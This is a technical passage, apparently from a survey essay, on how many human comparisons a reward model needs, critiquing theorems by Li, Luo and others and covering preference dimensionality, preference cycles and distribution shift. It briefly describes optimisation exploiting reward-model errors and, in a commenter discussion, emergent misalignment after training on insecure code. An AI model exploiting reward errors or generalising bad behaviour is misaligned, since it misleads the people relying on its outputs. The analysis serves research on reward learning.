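This bound applies to differences like those in the training data. Suppose the only features are length and accuracy. In 99% of comparisons, the longer response is also more accurate by the same amount, and in 1% it is less accurate by that amount. With 10,000 comparisons and nearly even choices, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is 0.02 for a pair of the common kind and 0.2 for the rare kind. Only about 100 comparisons separate the effect of length from that of accuracy. If optimisation produces long, inaccurate responses, the reward model's scores for them will depend on those 100 comparisons.

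More data of the same kind would help only slowly, and some features may not vary at all. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that for any number of comparisons n, there is a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses a fixed amount of true reward with a fixed probability. The comparisons barely cover one of the responses, so its estimated reward can be far too high. Their remedy is pessimism, which ranks policies by the lowest reward consistent with the data. This needs good coverage only of the policy one would like to find, because poorly covered alternatives get low scores.

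The number of features also matters for methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* derives minimax bounds for both DPO and reward model learning with linear rewards. The bounds depend on the sample size, the dimensions of the policy and reward classes, and the strength of the KL penalty.

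### Learning the features as well

Few people would expect human preferences to be linear in features known in advance. Li and colleagues replace the weighted sum with two unknown functions. One, ψ, computes k features of an input that lies on a d-dimensional surface. The other, f, turns these features into a reward:

$$r(x) = f\big(\psi(x)\big).$$

Both have s derivatives. Li and colleagues study decision problems with several steps, but their theorem on reward learning treats each step separately, so it also covers a single prompt and response. For a ReLU network fitted by maximum likelihood, it gives

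$$\text{mean squared error} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^{-2k/s}}{n}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n^{-2s/(2s+2k)}$$

at the best choice of ε, up to logarithms. The error is an average over the inputs that the judges compared, and a further theorem in the paper adds a factor for a changed policy. Neither d nor D appears in the exponent, so if preferences depend on only a few features, a small dataset should be enough.

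The proof bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities in terms of the number of distinguishable networks and how closely the best network can match the true reward, then uses the reference option to convert this into an error in the reward. The exponent contains 2k, where regression would have k, because the proof allows for an excess loss of order a when the best network is within a of the true reward. A squared error of ε² therefore requires $a = \varepsilon^2$ and a much larger network. But the curvature of the loss is never more than 1/4 for a plain pair, so the expected excess loss is at most of order a². A sharper proof could probably recover the regression exponent.

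A more serious problem is that the proof uses the same number of weights, of order $a^{-k/s}$, for each of the two functions the network has to approximate, f and ψ. That is right for f, which takes k inputs, but the inputs to ψ lie on a d-dimensional surface, where approximating a function with s derivatives generally requires about $a^{-d/s}$ weights. The paper's outline of the proof has d in this exponent, which is inconsistent with the k in the theorem.

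A simple example shows that this is more than a slip in notation. Any smooth reward between 0 and 1 can serve as its own feature, with f returning its input unchanged. Then k = 1, and the theorem gives an error of order $n^{-2s/(2s+2)}$ in any number of dimensions. With s = 2 and d = 10, that is $n^{-2/3}$, while Stone's argument shows that no method can guarantee better than $n^{-2/7}$. His argument also covers comparisons, because the information a choice gives about whether the reward has a small bump is at most proportional to the bump's squared height. The theorem therefore fails as stated whenever d is greater than 2k.

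One repair is to replace k with d, which gives a valid but much slower rate. The other is to assume that the features are easier to learn than the reward's dependence on them. For this proof, it is enough that ψ has at least $sd/k$ derivatives, which is 10 if s = 2, d = 10 and k = 2. Average brightness, the feature in the mug photograph example, qualifies because it is linear in the pixels. The earlier theorem on functions built in stages leads to the same conclusion, because the hardest stage sets the rate in that theorem.

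In practice, the features may not have to come from the comparisons, because a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a representation from large amounts of text. If that representation contains the k features in an accessible form, the comparisons only need to determine f, and the exponent with k is justified. Li and colleagues say their theorem explains why a small preference dataset is enough to fine-tune a large model. I think this explanation is plausible only if it includes pretraining. But if the pretrained representation omits something people care about, more comparisons won't reduce the resulting error unless training also changes the representation.

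### A guarantee that depends on every coordinate

Luo and colleagues don't assume a small set of features. They ask only that, for each available response, the reward have s derivatives as a function of D input coordinates. (They write d for this number.) Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry as well as other models of choice, including some that allow ties. With high probability, the squared error, summed over the responses and averaged over prompts, is at most of order

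$$D^{\lfloor s\rfloor+1}\,(\log n)^2\, n^{-s/(2s+D)},$$

plus a term that falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Here $\lfloor s\rfloor$ is s rounded down. The constant also grows with the number of responses, and it is larger if the loss is nearly flat or the comparisons link the responses poorly.

The exponent is half the one for regression, so the same guarantee requires the square of the number of examples. In regression, the squared error was roughly $\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^{-D/s}/n$. Luo and colleagues' bound is roughly

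$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^{-D/s}}{n}}.$$

Both are smallest, up to a constant, at $\varepsilon = n^{-s/(2s+D)}$, but the first is then of order $\varepsilon^2$ and the second of order $\varepsilon$. The second is the square root of the first because its proof bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss for all networks, including very poor ones. The gap varies much less for networks close to the true reward. Proofs that use this fact achieve the full exponent in regression, and nothing about comparisons seems to rule out doing the same here. The slower rate is therefore weak evidence that comparisons are harder to learn from than scores.

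Replacing D with d in this theorem would require changing its assumptions. Luo and colleagues assume that the prompts have a probability density over the whole D-dimensional space. A surface of lower dimension has zero volume, so data on it have no such density. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the mug photographs if they lie exactly on their two-dimensional surface. Adding a little noise to every pixel would make it apply, but with D = 10,000 in the exponent. One of the four authors, Guohao Shen, also worked on the regression bounds described earlier for data near a surface, so many of the tools for a better result already exist.

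The experiments are too limited to test the rate. Luo and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube, with two possible responses whose rewards were

$$r(x,1) = 2\sin\!\Big(4\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\sin x_i\Big), \qquad r(x,0) = -r(x,1),$$

where the weights $w_i$ were random. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons each, repeating every setting 50 times. Larger networks at first chose better responses, then worse ones as they began to fit noise. Many different sizes did nearly as well as the best, which is useful to know because developers cannot observe the smoothness of the reward.

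However, the main experiments keep both D and n fixed, so they don't test how one depends on the other. The reward also depends on only one number, the weighted sum inside the outer sine, so k is 1 and the problem is much easier than the worst case in ten dimensions. With s = 2, the theorem requires a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep at this sample size. Its bound on the squared error is about 1.9 million, before further constants. The rewards lie between −2 and 2, and the networks evidently learned them far more accurately than this bound guarantees.

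### When errors change the choice

Errors in a reward model do harm only if they lead to worse responses. Luo and colleagues therefore also bound the regret, the gold reward lost by choosing the response with the highest learned score instead of the best one. If the best response has a much higher gold reward than the others, even a crude reward model will rank it first.

Their margin condition limits how many prompts are close calls. For every alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with a probability of at most $\tfrac12+t$ must be no more than

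$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

With c = 1 and α = 1/2, the best response may win less than 60% of the time on at most 10% of prompts. With α = 2/3, the limit is 1%. An α near 0 imposes almost no restriction, while an α near 1 leaves almost no close calls. Under this condition, Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; (\text{squared error})^{1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

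and without it they get an exponent of 1/3.

A short calculation improves both exponents. The learned reward can rank a worse response above the best one only if its errors on the two responses add up to at least the gap between their true rewards. The regret on any prompt is therefore at most the sum of two errors. This means that, even without a margin condition, the average regret is at most a constant times the squared error raised to the exponent 1/2.

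With the condition, we can split the prompts by whether the gap is below t. Choices that lose less than t contribute at most t times the share of close calls, or about $t^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. For the others, the gap is at least t and at most the total error, so it is at most the squared total error divided by t. Balancing the two contributions gives an exponent of $1/(2-\alpha)$ on the squared error. The table shows both versions for a squared error of 0.01, with constants set to 1.

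| α | Regret from Luo and colleagues' exponent | Regret from the direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| approaching 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Clear preferences help in either case. Together with Luo and colleagues' rate for D = 10 and s = 2, the exponent implies that halving the regret takes about 2 million times as many comparisons without the condition, 16,000 times as many at α = 1/2, and 128 times as many as α approaches 1. But when judges are nearly unanimous, the loss is flat, so the constant in the bound on the reward error grows, though the exact size of the reward difference also matters less for the choice.

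Free text again fits the theory poorly. Replacing one word of the best response with a synonym usually gives another response that is almost as good, so nearly every prompt has a close call and α is near 0. Confusing two such responses does very little harm, but the pair still counts as a close call under the condition.

Luo and colleagues tested the value of clear preferences by corrupting between 10% and 80% of the comparisons. In each corrupted comparison, they replaced the probability that the first response wins with a random value between 40% and 60%, regardless of the true rewards. More corruption led to higher and more variable regret on clean test data. But any method would do worse with less informative labels, and the corruption did not change the gaps between the true rewards. The experiment supports careful labelling, but it does not test how regret depends on α.

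### One dataset, several answers

Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates but lie on a ten-dimensional surface, and the reward depends on two features, with s = 2. The table shows the number of comparisons each result gives for a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two rows treat the data as filling all 100 dimensions because those results cannot make use of the surface's lower dimension.

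| What the learner can rely on | Rate | n for a squared error of 0.01 | Factor to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward linear in 100 known features (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao) | 100/n | 10,000 | 2 |
| Two features already known (Li and colleagues' exponent) | $n^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 | 4 |
| Ten-dimensional surface, regression exponent | $n^{-2/7}$ | 10 million | 11 |
| Ten-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues' proof with d in place of k | $n^{-1/6}$ | 10¹² | 64 |
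| Smoothness alone, regression exponent | $n^{-1/26}$ | 10⁵² | 67 million |
| Smoothness alone (Luo and colleagues) | $n^{-1/52}$ | 10¹⁰⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

If the model has to learn from the comparisons which features matter, the bound rises from 10,000 comparisons to 10 million. The further increase to 10¹² comes only from the method of proof. These are upper bounds, so a particular reward may need far fewer comparisons. They also don't show that 10,000 is enough for any actual reward model, since the true constants could be large.

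### Choosing which responses to compare

All the theorems above take the pairs as given, but developers can choose them. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives generalisation from the structure of the comparison dataset instead of the geometry of the inputs. It represents responses as points in a network, where some links stand for human comparisons and others for the reward model's tendency to score similar responses similarly. The uncertainty about the difference in reward between two responses depends on the paths that connect them, much as in the example with ten responses.

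In a conventional dataset, which they call chain-structured, each response to a prompt is generated separately from beginning to end. In a tree-structured one, responses share an opening and then branch, so that two responses may be identical for several sentences before they diverge. For varied text and limited data, Qiu and colleagues derive that tree-structured data can reduce the variance of the learned reward by a factor of up to order

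$$\frac{\log n}{\log\log n}.$$

With a constant of 1, this factor is 4.7 for 100,000 comparisons and only 6.8 for a billion. A fivefold reduction in variance would be valuable to anyone paying for labels, but it would not make up for a poor exponent in the rate.

On three language tasks, models trained with tree-structured reward data won 65% of comparisons on average against those trained with chain-structured data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the data can matter, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation, because the win rate measures the quality of the final responses, whereas the theory predicts the variance of the reward model. The shared openings in tree-structured data also make it easier to tell which part of a response the judge objected to, which could improve training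 even if the variance formula were wrong. A direct test would train reward models on repeated samples of both kinds of data, at several values of n, and measure how much the models disagree.

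## How many dimensions do human preferences have?

Around ten thousand comparisons may be enough to learn a reward that depends on only a few features of a response, if the reward model already represents those features. Published counts of the features or directions that matter range from 4 to 256, but they refer to different things, and most describe a trained language model's internals rather than the people whose judgements it learned from.

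### Three different counts

The intrinsic dimension d describes how responses vary, while the preference dimension k is the number of features that affect a judgement. A third count is how many numbers it takes to tell one judge's reward from another's.

For the photographs of the mug, d is 2. If every judge simply prefers brighter photographs, k is 1 and the judges don't differ at all. Now suppose that each judge has a favourite brightness instead, and that judge i's reward falls with the squared distance from that favourite, $a_i$:

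$$-(b-a_i)^2 = -b^2 + 2a_i b - a_i^2,$$

where b is the photograph's brightness. The last term is the same for every photograph, so comparisons cannot reveal it. The preference dimension is still 1, but the judges now differ along one direction, because each has a different coefficient for b. Conversely, if everyone agreed on a score that combined ten features of a response, k would be 10 and the judges would not differ.

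The number of dimensions along which people disagree matters when developers want to fit a reward to each user. It also affects whether a single score can fit everyone's pooled comparisons.

### Rewards that differ from person to person

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build a reward model for many users on the assumption that people differ in only a few ways. Imagine a table with a row for each person, a column for each possible response, and that person's reward in each cell. If the table has rank B, every row is a weighted sum of the same B basis rows. Nobody could store such a table for text, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a context of 2,048 allow more than $10^{9{,}226}$ different texts. LoRe therefore trains a network that computes B basis rewards for any prompt and response, and gives each user a set of weights:

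$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_{ij}\,R_j(x,y), \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The weights sum to 1, so B − 1 numbers describe a user. During training, LoRe fits the basis rewards and the weights together by maximum likelihood. For a new user, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

Basis rewards could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed from a new user. For a reward that is linear in 4,096 known features, the bound from the previous section was a root mean squared error of 0.4 after 100,000 comparisons. With ten basis rewards, only nine numbers have to be learned for each new user, and the bound falls to 0.4 after about 220 comparisons. This assumes that the basis rewards are exactly right, and learning them still takes many comparisons from other people.

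Models in which each judge has a favourite point, as in the brightness example, also fit this scheme. Bose and colleagues describe an earlier method, PAL, that places each user's ideal response in a learned space and scores responses by their distance from it. If that space has q dimensions, expanding the square as above leaves one term that everyone shares and q terms whose coefficients vary between users, so the rewards have rank at most q + 1.

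Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts the preferences of unseen users better than earlier methods on several datasets. This is evidence that people's rewards share a good deal of structure, but it does not measure how many ways people differ, because the developer sets B before training. The weights also cannot be negative, so the basis may need one reward for users who want detail and another for users who want brevity, even though these users differ along a single direction. There may also be no suitable weights for a new user who cares about something no earlier user cared about.

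### Directions inside a trained model

Other researchers look for preference features in a language model's hidden states. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to all the differences. PCA finds the direction in which points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each of these directions, or components, can serve as a reward head.

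They justify this by arguing that the best reward direction w is approximately one of the components. The argument has a sign problem. If z is the difference between the two hidden states and w·z is small, then

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot z) \approx -\log 2 + \tfrac12\,w\cdot z - \tfrac18\,(w\cdot z)^2.$$

Their derivation shifts the differences so that they average zero, which removes the middle term. Among directions of equal length, the remaining expression is on average largest where the data vary least, so it favours the last component over the first. Only the middle term depends on the labels, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z and leaves the squared term unchanged. PCA therefore mostly finds the ways in which two responses to a prompt tend to differ, which is closer to measuring d than k.

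The experiments don't depend on the derivation. Using 2,048-dimensional hidden states from Gemma-2B-RM, a small reward model, one component ranked 96.4% of humour comparisons correctly, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on all the data. Choosing the best component after seeing the test scores cannot explain this result, because with about 80 test pairs per attribute, the best of 100 components guessing at random would reach only about 64%. Most of the high-scoring components were among the first 40.

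Luo, Yang and colleagues also tested combining 100 components, weighting each by how well it fitted five labelled pairs for the relevant attribute. Using more than 100 components did not improve results further. The best number also depended on how many labelled pairs were available for setting the weights, and with only three pairs, fewer components could work better. The result therefore doesn't show that preferences have 100 dimensions.

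In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used labels to choose the directions. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They kept the 128 directions whose activity was most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They then trained a small network, on about 1,000 examples per task, to compute a score from the hidden state's projections onto these 256 directions. Accuracy fell when they kept fewer directions and did not improve when they kept more.

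Even for the narrow task of telling safe answers from unsafe ones, a handful of dictionary directions was not enough. But a linear head uses just one direction, and if that direction isn't in the dictionary, approximating it may take many entries. The result therefore doesn't mean that safety depends on 256 features.

Both teams also tried random directions, which did surprisingly well. The table gives accuracy in percent and shows the better result where Luo, Yang and colleagues drew random directions in two ways.

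| Hidden states from | Test | Selected directions | Random directions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM, a reward model | five attributes | 90.0 | 84.8 | 71.4 (single head) |
| Llama3-8B-RM, a reward model | five attributes | 93.1 | 87.5 | 84.4 (single head) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model | five attributes | 79.6 | 63.0 | 74.6 (single head) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | safety (SafeRLHF) | 94.4 | 93.0 | 94.7 (whole hidden state) |
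| Gemma-2-9B-it | truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 93.6 | 90.7 | 93.6 (whole hidden state) |

In the first row, random directions achieve about 70% of the improvement over the single head. Much of that improvement must therefore come from the five labelled pairs, which the single head did not get, rather than from PCA. Random directions do much worse with the chat model, which had no reward-model training. This suggests that reward-model training had already made the hidden states vary mainly in ways that matter for preference.

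The SparseRM results suggest that hidden states are low-dimensional. Gemma-2-9B-it has hidden states of 3,584 numbers. If they varied equally in every direction and the preference depended on one direction, 256 random directions would capture about 7% of the variance in the reward, and the resulting score would rank about 59% of pairs correctly. On SafeRLHF, the actual score ranked 93% of pairs correctly. Either the hidden states vary mostly in far fewer than 3,584 directions, or safe and unsafe answers differ in many directions at once, but neither explanation determines k.

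The smallest count comes from *Alignment is Localized*, which studies how preference training affects a language model's internal activations. One of its methods is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. According to a passage quoted in an online essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, keeping only four components, with about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of the training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the activations and measuring the effect. But it describes what preference training changed in a model that could already write and understand text. People's judgements may depend on many features that the model already represented and that the training merely connected to its output.

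Researchers can also choose the dimensions in advance. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test whether a simple classifier can read six qualities from a reward model's hidden states: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They conclude that reward models have difficulty capturing several of these at once. The number six comes from the labels in two existing datasets rather than from a measurement. Some of the scores may also be uninformative about the models, because five different reward models score exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity test, as they would if the classifier always predicted the most common label. Named qualities also need not be independent. In Luo, Yang and colleagues' experiment, the weights for storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87.

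### Learning a randomly generated reward

One can also estimate dimension from how fast the error falls as data accumulate, since theory links the two. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) did this in an artificial world in *On Training in Imagination*. They study policies that learn inside a simulation made of two networks, a dynamics model that predicts the next state of the world and a reward model that predicts the reward. They ask how to divide a budget between examples for the two models.

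The state of their world consists of 12 numbers and each action of 4. Two "teacher" networks with fixed random weights determine the next state and the reward. "Student" networks then learn to imitate the teachers from 2,000 to 200,000 examples, with 100 repetitions at each size. The fitted curves for the mean squared error on new examples are

$$\text{reward error} = 90.4\,n^{-0.96}, \qquad \text{dynamics error} = 0.34\,n^{-0.11}.$$

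Multiplying the data by 100 therefore divides the reward error by 83 but the dynamics error by only 1.7. Halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes about 550 times as much.

This does not show that rewards are low-dimensional. Both students receive the same 16 numbers as input, so the dimension of the data cannot explain the gap. The reward does not have a small k either, because a teacher with random weights uses all 16 inputs. Solving $2s/(2s+k) = 0.96$ for k anyway, with s = 2, gives 0.17, which is not a meaningful number of features.

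A better explanation is that the reward student has the same architecture as its teacher. Some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's reward perfectly, so training has to estimate a fixed number of weights instead of an arbitrary smooth function. In such problems, as in ordinary linear regression, the error often falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, whatever the dimension.

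The dynamics student lacks this advantage. Its teacher ends by passing each output through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, and the student doesn't have this step. With random weights of the size that Timor and colleagues use, the numbers entering the tanh should typically be around 20 in magnitude. Most coordinates of the next state would then lie very close to −1 or 1, and could jump between the two after a small change in the input. The reward is one number and the next state is 12, which Timor and colleagues suggest is consistent with the gap. But the number of outputs alone would not change the exponent, because 12 errors that each fall as $n^{-0.96}$ add up to a total that falls at the same rate.

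Experiments with random teachers can show that a reward with many relevant inputs is sometimes easy to learn, because the experimenter knows exactly how the reward works. This doesn't establish that human rewards are easy to learn, since nobody knows of a small network that reproduces human judgement exactly, and the students were trained on exact scores rather than noisy choices between pairs. Sharma and Kaplan came closer to measuring the effect of dimension in their experiment with random teachers, because they varied the number of input features.

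### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because they are low-dimensional. On this view, evolution steers behaviour through a few channels in the brain, so that small genetic changes can adjust it. Passing motivation through so few channels loses information, which would explain why people's values are often inconsistent. The essay suggests that this inconsistency may be a sign of the compression that makes values learnable, although it is usually thought to make them harder to learn.

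The numerical part of the argument uses a 2004 bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on learning from demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The learner watches an expert, averages the discounted total of each feature, and looks for a policy with similar totals. To bring the policy's reward within ε of the expert's, the learner needs each average to be accurate to about $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt k)$, because errors in k features add up. Each total can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a standard bound on the error of an average, applied to all k features at once, it is enough to have

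$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations for a failure probability of at most δ. With the essay's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Horizon | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| about 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless if it took 20 billion samples, but that cutting this number by a factor of about 200 might make it feasible. However, the bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one, so it cannot show that high-dimensional values are unlearnable. Because it assumes that the features are known, it also grows almost in proportion to k, rather than exponentially as in the worst-case regression rates. Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the bound by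 100, nearly as much as raising k from 10 to 1,000.

Learning high-dimensional preferences looks much more feasible when the data are comparisons of single responses. If the features are known and the choices are nearly even, the linear bound from the previous section gives a squared error of 0.01 after about 4,000 comparisons for 10 features and 400,000 for 1,000 features. Luo, Yang and colleagues' dataset is larger than that. High dimension makes learning much harder when the learner also has to discover the features.

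The essay proposes collecting more and more comparisons on questions of value to see when predictions stop improving quickly. If k is about 10, it expects this to happen at around 150 comparisons. The linear bound offers some support for this, since at 150 comparisons it gives a root mean squared error of about 0.5 for 10 features and 5 for 1,000. But the error falls smoothly, so the curve may have no clear bend. The test would also count only what a learner has to add to the features it starts with.

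### One direction can presuppose a whole concept

A commenter on the essay offers further evidence from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways. Researchers often find that one or a few directions in the model's activations control the change. This might mean that the model represents morality in very few dimensions.

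Another commenter replies that such a direction only marks how strongly the model's existing concept of goodness applies, and doesn't describe goodness itself. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number, because the number means something only to a system that already knows about elephants.

The first commenter accepts the distinction but answers that the full concept must still fit in the weights. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, most of which serves other purposes. This limits the size of the concept, but the limit is far above what comparisons can teach. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit. If only a thousandth of those weights encoded the concept of goodness, and they could not be compressed, they would hold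 64 million bits. Teaching the concept through comparisons alone would then take at least 64 million of them.

Reward models don't have to learn the concept of goodness from scratch, because pretraining already supplies most of it. A small number of directions therefore suggests that a pretrained model needs few comparisons. It isn't evidence that human values have a short description, or that the model's concept of goodness matches ours in unfamiliar cases.

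Another objection is that even if evolution gave the brain simple reward signals, people learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. One commenter compares this to an AI system that has a simple loss function but learns complicated things from complicated data. If so, the small amount of information that genes can pass on would not usefully limit how complex people's values become.

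### When no single score fits

All the counts so far assume that a reward exists and ask how complicated it is. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example in which no single reward fits, although each person's preferences are perfectly consistent. Three people rank three responses, A, B and C, as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
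| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that matched every majority would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Adding features doesn't help, because the reward model must still combine them into a single number.

Training on these comparisons still produces scores, but they depend on which pairs the developers sampled. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores correctly predict each response's average win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. If the developers sample A, B and C equally often, each response wins half the time on average, and all three get the same score. If they sample C twice as often as each of the others, B does best because it usually beats C. The fitted scores are then about 0.17 for B, 0 for C and −0.17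 for A. With the same preferences, sampling A more often puts C on top, and sampling B more often puts A on top.

Optimisation can turn these small differences into large ones. With β = 0.1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities and optimises the scores 0.17, 0 and −0.17 ends up giving B 82% of the time, even though two of the three people prefer A to B.

Cycles are an extreme case of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model cannot match exactly. Munos and colleagues show that whenever there is such a mismatch, the fitted reward depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. There is no cycle, but under Bradley–Terry the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. Averaging over people with different rewards generally produces such mismatches, even if each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.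 More comparisons from the same source make the fitted scores more precise, but the scores still depend on the sampling distribution.

Munos and colleagues propose learning a preference model instead, which predicts which of two responses people prefer. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, that policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. They argue that this reflects a divided population better than a reward-maximising policy, which may switch from always giving one response to always giving another after a tiny change in the population. The KL penalty softens such switches when the scores are nearly equal, but the sampling can still influence which response ranks first.

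Giving each person a separate reward also removes the cycle. Three basis rewards are enough here, one for each ranking, and two numbers then specify each person's reward. But a developer who has to give all three people the same response must still decide whose preference counts.

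## What does a reward model do outside its training data?

The guarantees for reward learning limit a reward model's average error on the kinds of input that judges compared. Optimising a policy against the reward model changes the inputs it scores. If the optimised policy only changes how often familiar kinds of response occur, the reward model's average error is at most its training error times a factor that we can often calculate. If the policy produces new kinds of response, the comparisons may not limit the error, however many there are.

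### Familiar inputs in new proportions

Let p be the probability of an input in the training data, q its probability under the new policy, and e the reward model's error on it. An average under q is the same as an average under p in which each input counts q/p times. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the change in proportions from the error:

$$\mathbb{E}_q|e| = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q}{p}\,|e|\right] \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(q/p)^2\big]}}_{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^2\big]}.$$

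The factor C is the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound. Statisticians call $C^2-1$ the chi-squared divergence.

In the mug example, suppose the lamp settings x in the training photographs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while next week's have density $2(1-x)$, so dim settings are more common. No setting becomes more than twice as common as it was in training, and C is only 1.15.

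Best-of-N sampling makes a response $Nt^{N-1}$ times as likely, where t is the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. This ratio never exceeds N. If the training responses came from the starting policy, C is the ratio's root mean square, $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, which is about 2.9 for N = 16.

The factor C doesn't depend on n, so it doesn't change the rate at which the error falls as n grows. But the number of comparisons needed to offset C depends strongly on the intrinsic dimension d. At the regression rate, the root mean squared error falls as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, so reducing it by a factor of C takes $C^{(2s+d)/s}$ times as many comparisons. With s = 2 and N = 16, that is 24 times as many if d is 2, and about 1,600 times as many if d is 10.

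### Using what we know about the error

Density ratios can greatly exaggerate a shift. If the training photographs use only lamp settings 0 and 1, and next week's all use 0.5, the ratio is infinite, although a sensible reward model should cope. Li and colleagues therefore use a restricted chi-squared divergence, which considers only errors that belong to some class of functions $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal{Q}}(q,p) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{Q}} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_p\big[f^2\big]}.$$

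If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every function, this equals $C^2$. Suppose instead that the error is a linear function of the lamp setting. Its value at 0.5 is then the average of its values at 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed their root mean square, and the factor is 1. For a lamp at setting 2, twice as bright as any in the training data, the error is $2f(1)-f(0)$, which is at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the root mean squared training error. This bound depends on the restriction to linear errors, and with a more flexible class the error at setting 2 could be anything.

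Li and colleagues' main theorem applies this divergence to a policy that acts over H steps. Its data are n comparisons for each step and m observed transitions, which record how the situation changed after an action. The theorem bounds the error in the policy's estimated total reward, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$H\kappa_1\left(m^{-s/(2s+d)} + \sqrt{D/m}\right) + H(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)\, n^{-s_r/(2s_r+2d)},$$

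where $s_r$ is the smoothness of the reward. The numbers $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ add up $\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal{Q}}}$ over the steps. They measure how far the new policy's inputs differ from the transition data and from the comparisons, respectively. These two mismatches add instead of multiplying. For a prompt and a single response there are no transitions to learn, so only the error in the reward and its mismatch factor matter.

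The theorem's exponent for comparisons contains d, but the discussion after it uses the preference dimension k instead. The counterexample in the section on reward-learning rates rules out k in general, so d is the safer reading. The theorem also assumes that all possible inputs lie on the d-dimensional surface, so it guarantees nothing about inputs off this surface.

### When new inputs concentrate where data are thin

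If the ratio q/p has no upper limit, we can go back to counting training inputs near a new one. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describe the shift by a transfer exponent γ. Roughly, a ball of radius h around a new input must have at least $h^\gamma$ times as much probability in the training data as under the new distribution. Their results are for classification, but the cell argument shows what γ does in regression. If new inputs fill d dimensions, the ball contains about $nh^{d+\gamma}$ training inputs instead of $nh^d$, and the squared error becomes

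$$n^{-2s/(2s+d+\gamma)}.$$

The shift acts like γ extra dimensions.

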